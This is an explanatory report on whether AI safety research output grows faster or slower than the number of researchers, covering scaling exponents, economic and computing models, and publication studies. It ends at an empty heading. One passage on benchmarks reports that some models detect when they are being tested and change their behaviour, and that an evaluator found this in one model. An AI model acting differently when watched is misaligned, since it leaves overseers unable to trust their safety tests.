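# Does AI safety research output grow faster or slower than the number of researchers?

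## What it means for research output to scale with headcount

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, work out how to train them to behave as intended, and build ways to monitor them in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the technical side into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. It leaves out AI policy research, which some counts of the field include. The field grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026).

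People who fund, train or hire AI safety researchers have a practical reason to ask whether doubling the number of researchers would double their output. Output might more than double, since researchers in a larger field can specialise and learn from more colleagues. It might also grow more slowly than the field, since researchers can duplicate each other's work or run out of easier problems.

### The scaling formula

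Researchers who study this question usually fit a power law:

Y = cN^β

In the formula Y = cN^β, N is the number of researchers, Y is their output over some period, and c is a constant that sets the general level of productivity. The scaling exponent β (some sources write α) is the quantity of interest. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, fitted the formula to hundreds of subfields of physics, mathematics and economics. Much of the method comes from research on cities, where N is usually population.

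Dividing both sides by N gives output per researcher, Y/N = cN^(β−1). When β is above 1 (superlinear scaling), output per researcher rises as numbers grow. When β equals 1 (linear), it stays level, and when β is below 1 (sublinear), it falls. Doubling N multiplies total output by 2^β:

| β | Total output after doubling N | Output per researcher after doubling N | Growth in N needed to double output |
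|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ×1.15 | ×0.57 | ×32 |
| 0.75 | ×1.68 | ×0.84 | ×2.52 |
| 1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| 1.1 | ×2.14 | ×1.07 | ×1.88 |
| 1.25 | ×2.38 | ×1.19 | ×1.74 |

When headcount doubles, exponents of 1.1 and 1.25 lead to modestly different increases in output. The difference between 0.2 and 0.75 is much larger, because a field needs 32 times as many people to double its output at 0.2 and about 2.5 times as many at 0.75.

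The constant c and the starting size both drop out of the doubling calculation, so under the formula, going from 50 researchers to 100 has the same proportional effect on output as going from 5,000 to 10,000. This is a strong assumption, and real fields can break it. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) found that the exponent for quantum computing jumped in the mid-1990s, after a series of technical breakthroughs.

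Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

log Y = log c + β log N

β is therefore the slope of output against headcount on log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor. Researchers usually estimate β by plotting one point per subfield, university or year and fitting a line by least squares.

Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, point out that this procedure assumes independent data points and equal scatter (in logs) around the line for small and large units. It also requires dropping every unit with zero output. A high R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, does not establish that the power law is the right model. Leitão and colleagues tested five statistical models on 15 datasets about cities and found a model compatible with the data for only three of the datasets. So an exponent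 of 1.04 with a narrow error bar is poor evidence of rising returns, because the error bar is reliable only if the model is right.

### Average and marginal output

Average output is Y/N. Marginal output is the extra total output that comes with one more researcher, which is the derivative of Y with respect to N:

dY/dN = βcN^(β−1) = β × (Y/N)

Marginal output is thus β times average output. In a field of 100 researchers who produce 200 papers a year, or two each, one more researcher raises the annual total by about 0.4 papers if β is 0.2, 1.5 if β is 0.75, and 2.5 if β is 1.25.

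These figures are changes in the field's total, which need not match the number of papers the newcomer writes. At β = 0.75, the newcomer may well write two papers, like everyone else, while the other hundred researchers together write half a paper fewer because someone else reached a result first. At β = 1.25, the extra half-paper comes from colleagues the newcomer has helped.

Marginal output is positive whenever β is above zero. A field with sublinear scaling still gets more done with each person who joins, and only the average falls. *Socio-economic urban scaling properties* gives a handy approximation: output per head changes by (β−1) times the proportional change in N. At β = 0.75, then, 1% more researchers means about 0.25% less output per researcher. (This works for small changes only. For a doubling it would give a fall of 25%, when the true figure is 16%.)

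β also determines how fast marginal output declines as a field grows. The field has to grow sixteenfold before an additional researcher adds half as much if β is 0.75, but only about 2.4 times if β is 0.2. Hiring can therefore still make sense for a funder when β is somewhat below 1, as long as the marginal output is worth the cost of the extra person.

### What N counts

The same field can have an exponent above or below 1 depending on how the analyst counts its people. A person with five papers counts as one unique author but five author instances. Dong and colleagues used both counts on the same papers and got exponents above 1 with unique authors and below 1 with author instances (1.07 and 0.96 in mathematics).

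Papers divided by author instances equals one over the average number of authors per paper, so an exponent below 1 on that count means only that larger subfields have larger teams. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the average team in AI at about 2.5 authors per paper in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. Papers per author instance therefore fell from about 0.40 to 0.22, and would have done so even if each researcher's productivity had not changed.

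Counting unique authors comes closer to what "number of researchers" ordinarily means, but it gives a student who helped with one project the same weight as someone who has worked only on AI safety for ten years. The difference matters in this field because only about 22% of authors had more than one paper among the AI safety and ethics papers analyzed in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

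Full-time equivalents (FTEs) deal with this by counting work instead of people. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, defines the measure as hours spent on research and development divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for R&D statistics, treats FTEs and headcount as separate quantities. Suppose a field of 100 full-time researchers adds another 100 who each work half-time, and output rises by 50%. FTEs have also risen by 50%, so β is 1 when measured by FTEs, but headcount has doubled, so β is 0.58 when measured by headcount.

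Exponents from research on cities need particular care because N is the city's whole population. Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks (2014), in *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas*, found that the number of scientific papers rises with population at an exponent of roughly 1.7. They warn that this does not show that scientists get more done in big cities, since staff and students may prefer to live there, or public money may favour those cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007), in *Invention in the city*, found that patents grow faster than urban population, but so does the number of inventors, and output per inventor stays essentially constant. The same data would give a superlinear exponent if N counted residents and a roughly linear one if it counted inventors.

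### Teams, organisations and fields

Analysts measure β at three levels: the team (the people who write a paper together or work in one group), the organisation (a university, company or institute) and the field (everyone who works on a subject). Applying the exponent from whichever level has the best data to the other levels leads to errors, because fields do not grow in the way that teams do.

If a field has ten equal organisations, each with an internal exponent of 0.75, and all ten double in size, the field's output rises by a factor of 1.68. If ten new organisations of the same size open instead and work on different problems, output doubles, so the field's exponent is 1 even though each organisation scales sublinearly. If the new ten pick the same problems as the old ten, the number of papers may double while the number of distinct results barely increases. An organisation that grows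 by hiring from its rivals raises its own output without adding researchers to the field.

*The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (Burghardt, He and colleagues, 2020) found that in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology, the number of institutions rises more slowly than the number of researchers, so growth adds institutions and also makes the average one larger. In the same data, papers per researcher hardly depend on an institution's size, but team size and the number of collaborations per researcher increase with it. Using collaboration as a proxy for output would therefore suggest increasing returns that the paper counts don't show.

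Even at a single level, the answer can depend on where the boundary is drawn, and AI safety has no official boundary. Leitão and colleagues cite work on carbon dioxide emissions in which β moved from one side of 1 to the other when the analysts used metropolitan areas instead of city limits.

### Many units at one time, or one unit over time

A cross-sectional exponent comes from comparing units of different sizes at one date, and a longitudinal exponent comes from following one unit as it grows. The question about AI safety is longitudinal because it concerns the growth of one field, but cross-sectional data are much easier to find.

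The way output scales across laboratories can differ widely from the way it scales within one laboratory as it hires. Suppose a laboratory of 10 people produces 20 papers a year and one of 100 people produces 400, because the larger has better equipment. On logarithmic axes, a line through the two points has a slope of 1.3. But if each laboratory keeps producing the same number of papers per person as it hires, doubling its staff exactly doubles its output. The slope is above 1 because of the larger laboratory's equipment, so neither laboratory could achieve it by adding staff alone.

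Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, derive a general relation between cross-sectional and longitudinal exponents. The cross-sectional exponent equals the average longitudinal exponent plus two terms, which depend on whether large units differ from small ones in their baseline productivity and in their own exponents. The two kinds of exponent agree only if these terms are zero or cancel out. For total wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent across cities is about 1.13, while the average within cities is between 4 and 5.

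Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019) report a more hopeful result in *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*. Longitudinal exponents varied among 5,507 Brazilian municipalities, but their average approached the cross-sectional value once the researchers removed external influences and kept only the cities that grew fast enough. These conditions are hard to meet in a young research field, where money, computing power and public interest have all changed along with the number of people.

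Longitudinal exponents include the effect of anything else that changes output over the same years. If headcount grows by 20% a year, and better tools would have raised output per researcher by 10% a year anyway, the fitted β is about 1.5 even though the true effect of adding people is linear. Bettencourt and colleagues' longitudinal study of six emerging fields relates each year's new papers to the number of authors who are new that year, not to everyone active in the field. The numbers of new and active authors rise proportionally while a field grows exponentially, but diverge once recruitment slows.

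### Papers, citations and progress

Each measure of output has its own exponent. Papers are the easiest to count. Citations add some information about whether other researchers found the work useful, and their exponent is often higher. *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* (2019) shows that, for collaborations, the exponent for total citations is the sum of the exponents for papers and for citations per paper. If the number of papers is linear in the number of authors and citations per paper rise with an exponent of 0.15, total citations scale with an exponent of 1.15. Larger groups may get more citations per paper without doing better work. Nomaler and colleagues note that authors may prefer to cite people from their own country or university, and a bigger group has more such people.

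Funders of AI safety want progress on the problem, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Part of the problem is telling whether a given model is safe to release. Casper and colleagues describe a steady supply of new benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do or tend to do), which developers soon game or max out. Some models now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour and goals match what its developers intend). In a year like that, the number of papers on evaluation could double while researchers became less able to tell whether a model is safe to release.

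Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises with the square root of the number of papers. In a field where papers grow in proportion to researchers, doubling the researchers then doubles the papers but multiplies progress by only 1.41. But paper counts can also understate what a field achieves. In Dong and colleagues' data, papers on storage rings and colliders have almost 18 authors on average, and the subfield produces far fewer papers than its number of authors would predict. Such experiments need many scientists working together and may produce only one paper.

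## Models that predict rising or falling returns to more researchers

A fitted exponent describes how output changed with headcount, but it does not explain why. The models below start from assumptions about how researchers work, and the exponent follows from those assumptions. Most of the models come from the study of parallel computers, open-source software and economic growth, so their assumptions may not fit a research field.

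### Specialisation and exchange

Specialisation raises output per person when it reduces how much each person has to learn. Suppose a project needs two skills, and each takes three months of every year to learn and keep up. Someone working alone has six productive months left. Two people who take one skill each have nine productive months apiece, so doubling the headcount triples the total, from 6 months to 18. Going from two people to four only doubles it, because each person already has just one skill to learn.

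Exchange of ideas could raise returns for longer, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. N people form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs among 10 people and 4,950 among 100. Suppose each person writes *a* papers a year unaided, and each pair adds another 2*b* papers by sharing ideas and tools. Total output is then:

Y = aN + bN(N−1) ≈ aN + bN²

No single power law fits this curve, but it has an effective exponent at each size, which is its slope on log-log axes:

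effective β = 1 + bN/(a + bN)

The effective exponent (β) is one plus the share of output that comes from exchange, so it rises from about 1 in a small field towards 2 in a very large one. If *a* is 2 papers and *b* is 0.01, 10 people produce about 21 papers (β = 1.05), 100 people produce 300 (β = 1.33), and 1,000 people produce 12,000 (β = 1.83).

The last figure is unrealistic because it requires each person to write 12 papers a year with the help of 999 colleagues. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (Lera and Sornette, 2019) points out that people can maintain only a limited number of social ties, usually estimated at between 100 and 250 stable relationships (Dunbar's number). If each researcher can keep up 50 useful working contacts, exchange adds at most half a paper per person, and 1,000 people produce about 2,500 papers. Output therefore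 grows linearly again beyond about 50 people. A bigger field might still help people find better contacts, but that would probably raise output less than having more contacts does.

Returns can also rise because some tasks are impossible for teams below a certain size. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, describe an experiment in which three linked robots could cross a gap too wide for one. They add that the advantage disappears if the gap widens as the team grows. Similarly, a research field that takes on harder projects as it grows may show no rise in output per person, even if its larger teams can do what smaller ones could not.

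### Coordination costs

Contacts also take up time. Lera and Sornette start with output that grows as a power of N and subtract a cost for every pair of people who have to coordinate:

Y = pN^β − qN²

If β is below 2, output peaks at a group size of (pβ/2q)^(1/(2−β)) and then falls. With β = 1, p = 2 papers and q = 0.01, a group of 50 produces 75 papers a year, a group of 100 produces 100, and a group of 200 produces none because coordination takes up all its time. This is the exchange model with the sign of the pair term reversed, so whether contacts raise or lower output depends on whether an average contact saves more time than it takes.

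Groups avoid most of the coordination overhead by not having everyone talk to everyone. If 1,000 people split into 100 groups of 10, and one representative of each group deals with the other groups, the overhead term falls from 1,000² (a million) to 100 × 10² + 100² (20,000). Lera and Sornette show that the overhead grows as N^(4/3) instead of N² with the best group size, and becomes almost proportional to N with many layers of groups. Researchers at separate organisations can publish without coordinating, so this overhead probably limits teams and companies much more than it limits a whole field.

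### Work that has to happen in sequence

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a job runs on more processors. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest can be divided evenly, N workers need a fraction s + (1−s)/N of the time that one worker needs. The speed-up is the inverse of that fraction:

speed-up = N / (1 + s(N−1))

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 months, of which 5 months of work must be done in sequence and the rest can be split evenly among any number of people. Ten people would finish in 14.5 months, 100 people in just under 6, and 1,000 people in 5.1. The project can't take less than 5 months, so adding people can never make it more than 20 times faster. At 100 people the effective exponent is 0.16, meaning that 1% more people would speed up the work by only about 0.16%.

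Some sequential steps are outside researchers' control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The US drug regulator met to discuss the vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. The regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, and more vaccine scientists would not have shortened that notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect abundant research labour to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

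Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Gustafson's law, which Gunther (2008) explains in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, assumes that the work grows with the number of workers. The speed-up is s + (1−s)N, where s is the sequential share of the work and N is the number of workers. For 100 people and a sequential share of 5%, that is about 95, compared with 17 under Amdahl's law. In AI safety, Amdahl's law fits a single task with a deadline, such as testing a model before its release, while Gustafson's law fits a field that starts more projects as more people arrive, provided there are enough worthwhile projects.

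### Racing and duplicated work

Researchers can also work in parallel by trying different approaches to the same problem. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) studies this for computer programs whose running time depends on chance. N copies of the program start together, and all stop when the fastest finishes. The speed-up is the average time of a single run divided by the average time of the fastest of N runs, so it depends on how much running times vary.

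In the simplest case, an approach is equally likely to succeed in any month, however long it has been running, and takes T months on average. The chance that one approach is still unfinished after t months is e^(−t/T). The chance that N independent approaches are all unfinished is this raised to the power N, or e^(−Nt/T), so the first success takes T/N months on average. With ten teams, the first success therefore comes ten times sooner on average than with one, so returns are linear.

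Adding teams brings diminishing returns if every approach takes some minimum time. If each approach takes 6 months plus a random period that averages 30 months, the first team to finish takes an average of 36 months when there is one team, 9 months when there are 10, and 6.3 months when there are 100. Going from one team to 10 saves 27 months, but going from 10 to 100 saves less than three.

Racing can even produce rising returns when completion times vary widely. If each team's approach takes either 1 year or 100 years with equal probability, one team needs 50.5 years on average and five teams need about 4.1, which is about 12 times faster. But a single team that switched approaches after each unsuccessful year would need only two years on average. Most of the apparent gain comes from comparing the five teams with one that never gives up. According to Hamann and Reina, computer scientists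 have raised the same objection to speed-ups of more than N times from N processors, which may only show that the single-processor program was poor.

All of this assumes that the approaches are independent. If every team shares a mistaken assumption, a hundred teams may do no better than one. Failure can also be hard to interpret because, as Wu observes in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, it may be a sign of a bad approach or of a hard problem. More teams with new ideas would help if the approach was bad, but a hard problem may need more work on approaches already tried.

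When many teams race to solve the same problem, they produce only one solution, but the race can still be worth the money. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the US Air Force had the best case for parallel projects when it wanted a large advance, did not know which design would work, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Accidental duplication is harder to justify. Suppose researchers each pick one of 100 equally good problems at random, without knowing the others' choices. On average, 100 researchers cover 63 different problems and 200 cover 87. Doubling the headcount therefore raises the number of distinct results by 37%, an exponent of 0.45, although the number of papers may well double.

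### The economists' law of motion

Economists combine crowding with the growing difficulty of research in a single equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−φ)N^λ

A is the level of technology or knowledge, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. N is research effort, and θ is a constant. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit the equation, uses β where this report uses φ.

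The parallel-effort exponent λ describes how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time, with existing knowledge held fixed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 1.41 rather than 2. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. The harder-ideas exponent φ describes how the growth rate changes as knowledge accumulates. If φ is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate for the same number of researchers.

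In the long run, A grows at λ/φ times the rate of N, because A can grow at a steady rate only if A^(−φ)N^λ stays constant. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 1, if the research workforce grows 20% a year, A eventually grows 10% a year. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, λ is 1 and φ is 0, so a one-off doubling of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate of A.

Neither λ nor φ is the same as the publication exponent β. Suppose that over ten years a field doubles its headcount and also doubles its annual number of papers, so β is 1. With λ at 0.5, the extra people raise the growth rate of knowledge by a factor of 1.41. If knowledge also doubled over the decade and φ is 1, the greater difficulty halves the growth rate. The field ends up with twice as many papers a year and a growth rate of knowledge 29% lower than at the start. (In absolute terms, the yearly addition to A is 41% larger, so it also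 matters whether A is a quantity that people value in proportional or absolute terms.)

The equation is hard to apply to a young field. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers can miss progress that comes from neighbouring fields or from more computing power for experiments. They also say that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If safety researchers rely on advances made by other AI researchers, the choice between the two counts could change the estimate of λ considerably. Erdil and colleagues write that in many practical cases, no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0).

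### Lotka's law and Price's law

Some researchers publish far more than others, and two well-known laws describe how unequal they are. Under Lotka's law, the number of people who have written k papers is:

C/k^n

C is the number of people who have written exactly one paper, and n is usually about 2. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, fitted the law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, the fitted law gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three.

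Multiplying the size of each group by the number of posts per researcher and adding the results gives the total number of posts. Every term is proportional to C, so doubling C doubles the total, and McAleese concludes that output grows linearly with the number of researchers. But the calculation assumes that n stays the same as the field grows, so it would give a linear result for any field, whatever happened to real productivity. It is therefore not evidence that returns in AI safety are linear. McAleese expects extra researchers to help progress more if large problems can be split into parts.

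Even with a fixed n, the total is proportional to headcount only if n is above 2. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) explain why in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, which discusses open-source software projects whose output grew as headcount to an average power of about 4/3. Suppose the share of people who contribute more than r is proportional to r^(−μ), where a smaller μ means a more unequal group. In a group of N people, the largest contribution is typically around the value that one person in N exceeds, which grows as N^(1/μ). If μ is below 1, the largest contributors dominate the total, so the total also grows as N^(1/μ), faster than headcount. If μ is above 1 (n above 2), the total grows linearly.

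In Lotka's law, μ is n − 1, so McAleese's n of 2.3 corresponds to a μ of 1.3 and linear growth. An n of 1.75 would give a μ of 0.75 and an exponent of 4/3. A larger group would then have higher output per head because it is more likely to include someone extraordinary, even if nobody helps anyone else. Unequal output does not seem to fully explain the increasing returns in software, though. For the Apache web server, Sornette and colleagues measured a μ of 0.92, which implies an exponent of about 1.09, but they fitted one of about 1.5.

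According to Price's law, half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors, so 10 people produce half the work in a field of 100, and 20 do in a field of 400. In an early version of the post, McAleese concluded that productivity grows only linearly while the number of contributors grows exponentially.

The conclusion does not follow, because Price's law describes how concentrated output is and does not determine the total. If 400 people write 800 papers, then under Price's law the top 20 wrote 400 of them. If the field grows to 1,600 people who write 3,200 papers, the top 40 wrote 1,600. Price's law holds in both cases, and output has grown in proportion to headcount.

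Price's law implies falling returns only if each top contributor's output is also assumed to stay constant. At 20 papers each, the top 40 of the 1,600 people would write 800 papers and the whole field 1,600. Output would then grow as √N, a β of 0.5. If headcount grew exponentially, output would too, at half the logarithmic rate. For example, if headcount rises 28% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety researchers since 2000, √N rises 13% a year. David M. Perlman made the point about exponential growth in a comment on the post in October 2022. McAleese agreed and replaced the section with the one on Lotka's law, which another commenter, puffymist, had recommended after rejecting Price's law as inaccurate.

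### Logarithmic returns

If returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in effort should produce linear growth in output. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for logarithmic returns in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). The argument concerns problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, and that it is completely solved once people have spent D units of effort on it and not solved at all before then.

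For many research problems, nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt represents this ignorance by treating every order of magnitude within some range as equally likely. If the range runs from L to U, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is:

chance of success = ln(z/L) / ln(U/L)

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each of the four tenfold ranges equally likely. Each tenfold increase in total effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years therefore helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total effort so far, so it is ten times as high after 100 researcher-years as after 1,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain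 assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same idea to compare causes. It defines tractability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve, and takes 10% as its baseline.

In this formula, z is all the effort people have ever put into the problem, whereas N in the power law is the number of people working on it now. A field with constant headcount still adds to z every year, so under logarithmic returns each year's work is worth less than the last.

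The prediction depends on how little people know about the problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt notes that if a task includes a predictable part that requires 1,000 units, the first 999 units cannot solve it, however easy the rest is. The formula also assumes that a solution exists. In replies to a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable, and accepts that all-or-nothing success is not always a good model. Much of AI safety research does not fit that model well, since a better way of monitoring AI systems can be useful without solving the whole problem.

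A companion post extends the argument to fields with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that each require 1 unit of resources, ten that require 10, ten that require 100 and ten that require 1,000. If researchers solve the easiest first, the successive groups of ten require 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Each tenfold increase in total resources therefore adds about the same number of solutions. This claim covers a field's actual results, not only what people should expect when they don't know how hard a problem is.

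Returns follow the logarithmic pattern less closely when few problems are left. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with effort spread evenly across the unsolved ones. Under logarithmic returns, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of an extra unit. In the simulation, that value fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the discrepancy matters much in practice, because researchers in most fields find new questions as they answer old ones.

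### Telling the models apart

Several of these models can produce the same exponent, and analysts sometimes disagree about its value. Sornette and colleagues found rising returns in open-source software, but Scholtes and colleagues later found falling returns in all 58 projects they examined. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects, since the 58 were mostly larger. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying both methods to both sets of projects. Of the 58 projects, 55 had rising returns under Sornette's method and none did under Scholtes's.

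Sornette's team compared five days' output with the number of people active in those same five days, whereas Scholtes's team compared a week's output with the number active over 295 days. Gut and Goldman also found that Sornette's team had apparently left out statistically weak results, which removed many slopes close to zero. Restoring those results reduced the number of projects with rising returns from 55 to 42. Under Scholtes's method, leaving out each project's first 330 days, when a few people may upload code written earlier, raised the number with rising returns from none to 11 of the 57 projects that still had enough data.

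More detailed observations could separate the mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Exchange of ideas | The typical researcher's output rises with the number of contacts, then levels off |
| A few very productive people | Average output rises with group size, but the median does not |
| Coordination costs | Splitting a large group into smaller ones raises its output |
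| Sequential work | Adding people stops making projects finish sooner |
| Duplication | Papers keep pace with headcount, but distinct results do not |
| Harder problems | Output per researcher falls over the years even at constant headcount |

The effects of crowding and harder problems are especially difficult to separate in a field that grows steadily, because headcount and accumulated knowledge rise together. A sudden change in headcount would make them easier to separate. If the number of researchers doubled within a year, the field's stock of knowledge would hardly have changed, so an immediate drop in distinct results per researcher would suggest crowding or the newcomers' inexperience, which should fade as they learn. If half the researchers then left, output per person should recover if crowding was the cause, but not if the remaining problems had become harder.

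## Papers and authors counted across whole fields

Sudden changes in headcount are rare, so most of the evidence on whole fields comes from ordinary publication records. The fitted exponents mostly lie between 0.8 and 1.4, and some of the variation comes from analysts counting people differently.

### Six fields as they grew

Bettencourt and colleagues compared the number of papers published each year in six young fields with the number of new authors that year. They found most of the papers by keyword search. For cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe, they instead collected every paper that cited at least one of twelve landmark articles and reviews, because a keyword search would also have returned papers about economic inflation.

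| Field | β | Effect on yearly papers when yearly new authors double |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, from about 1,000 new authors a year | 1.37 | ×2.58 |
| Quantum computing, before that | 1.00 | ×2.00 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | ×2.50 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | ×2.43 |
| Cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) | 1.13 | ×2.19 |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 0.87 | ×1.83 |
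| Prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) | 0.78 | ×1.72 |

Bettencourt and colleagues read an exponent above 1 as a sign of vitality and new opportunities, and say that one below 1 typically marks a dying subject, in which each new paper takes more people. Quantum computing fits this, since its exponent rose with the breakthroughs of the mid-1990s. But the number of new authors passed 1,000 a year at about the same time, so the data don't show how much of the rise came from the discoveries and how much from the field's size.

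Bird flu fits this explanation badly, because its exponent is below 1 even though the same paper describes the field as very young and growing fast, with no sign of saturation. A simpler explanation may be that biomedical papers have more authors. Bettencourt and colleagues had expected theoretical physics to have the highest exponents, because a new theory group needs hardly any equipment. They suggest that heavy funding and media attention raised the exponents for nanotubes and quantum computing. If so, those exponents reflect the combined effect of more researchers and more money.

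Counting only newcomers can also push β above 1. Suppose each author writes one paper a year and nobody leaves. If 100 people join in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, the field publishes 100, 300 and then 700 papers. The slope of papers against newcomers is 1.4, even though output per researcher is constant, because earlier arrivals keep publishing. The slope is even steeper if recruitment slows.

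This may have happened with cosmological inflation. Its cumulative number of authors rose in almost a straight line for more than 20 years, so about the same number of people must have joined each year, while the number already in the field kept growing. The exponent of 1.28 is therefore weak evidence that inflation researchers became more productive.

All six cases are also fields that took off, so the sample leaves out subjects that attracted a few dozen people and then faded. The table of results gives margins of error for many of the model's parameters, but not for the exponents.

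### Subfields of different sizes

Dong and colleagues used far more data, but their exponents are cross-sectional. They sorted papers into subfields by the subject codes attached to them. The data cover about 390,000 physics papers in 851 subfields, 706,000 mathematics papers in 767 and 242,000 economics papers in 129, mostly from the 1970s to the early 2010s. For each subfield, they counted all papers and authors over the whole period.

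| Discipline | Papers against unique authors | Papers against author instances | Citations against unique authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1.036 | 0.877 | 1.087 |
| Physics, papers with at most ten authors | 1.091 | 0.980 | 1.146 |
| Mathematics | 1.074 | 0.962 | 1.157 |
| Economics | 1.010 | 0.947 | 1.148 |

The increasing returns are small when each author is counted only once. A mathematics subfield with ten times as many authors as another has about 19% more papers per author. The difference is 9% in physics and 2% in economics, though the margin of error for the economics exponent (±0.01) extends down to 1, which would mean papers grow in proportion to authors. Dropping papers with more than ten authors raises the physics exponent because it removes the large collider collaborations.

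Dong and colleagues call these returns marginal and much weaker than the returns to size in cities. They speculate that scientific output may be harder than industrial output to raise through expansion alone. Size is also a poor predictor of which subfields have unusually many papers for their number of authors. Classical general relativity ranks third in physics on that measure but 200th by size, and quantum information ranks fourth on that measure but 49th by size.

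Exponents this close to 1 are sensitive to small errors. Dong and colleagues treated authors with the same surname and initials as one person. When they checked 200 pairs of matched papers in one physics subfield, 9% turned out to be by different people. Such mistakes are probably more common in large subfields, which have more people who share a name. If they hid 9% of the authors in a subfield 100 times the size of another, and none in the smaller one, a truly linear relation would show up as an exponent of 1.02. (The method also splits some people in two, which works in the opposite direction.)

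The fitting method matters about as much. Ordinary least squares treats the author count as exact and attributes all the scatter to the paper count. Reversing the two variables would divide each exponent by its R², giving 1.10 for both physics and mathematics. The bias can be far larger in noisier data. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of social network science, fitted a line to artificial data with a true exponent of 0.8 and got 0.47.

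### Unique authors or author instances

An invented example shows how the same papers can give an exponent above 1 for unique authors and below 1 for author instances:

| | Small subfield | Large subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Unique authors | 10 | 100 |
| Papers that carry each author's name | 2 | 5 |
| Author instances | 20 | 500 |
| Authors per paper | 1 | 2 |
| Papers | 20 | 250 |

Papers per unique author rise from 2 to 2.5, which gives an exponent of 1.10, while papers per author instance fall from 1 to 0.5, which gives 0.78. People in the large subfield put their names on more papers and have more coauthors on each, but the first change is larger.

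The same thing happens in the real data, on a smaller scale. The two mathematics exponents together imply that in a subfield with ten times as many authors, each author's name appears on about 31% more papers and teams are about 10% larger. Dividing 1.31 by 1.10 gives the 19% rise in papers per author.

That rise in papers per author does not necessarily mean that people in large subfields get more done, because occasional contributors count as full authors. If a larger share of people in large subfields work on nothing else, papers per author will be higher there even if a month of work produces the same number of papers everywhere. Publication databases do not record how people divide their time, so analysts cannot count full-time equivalents instead of authors.

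### Papers accumulate, but unique authors do not

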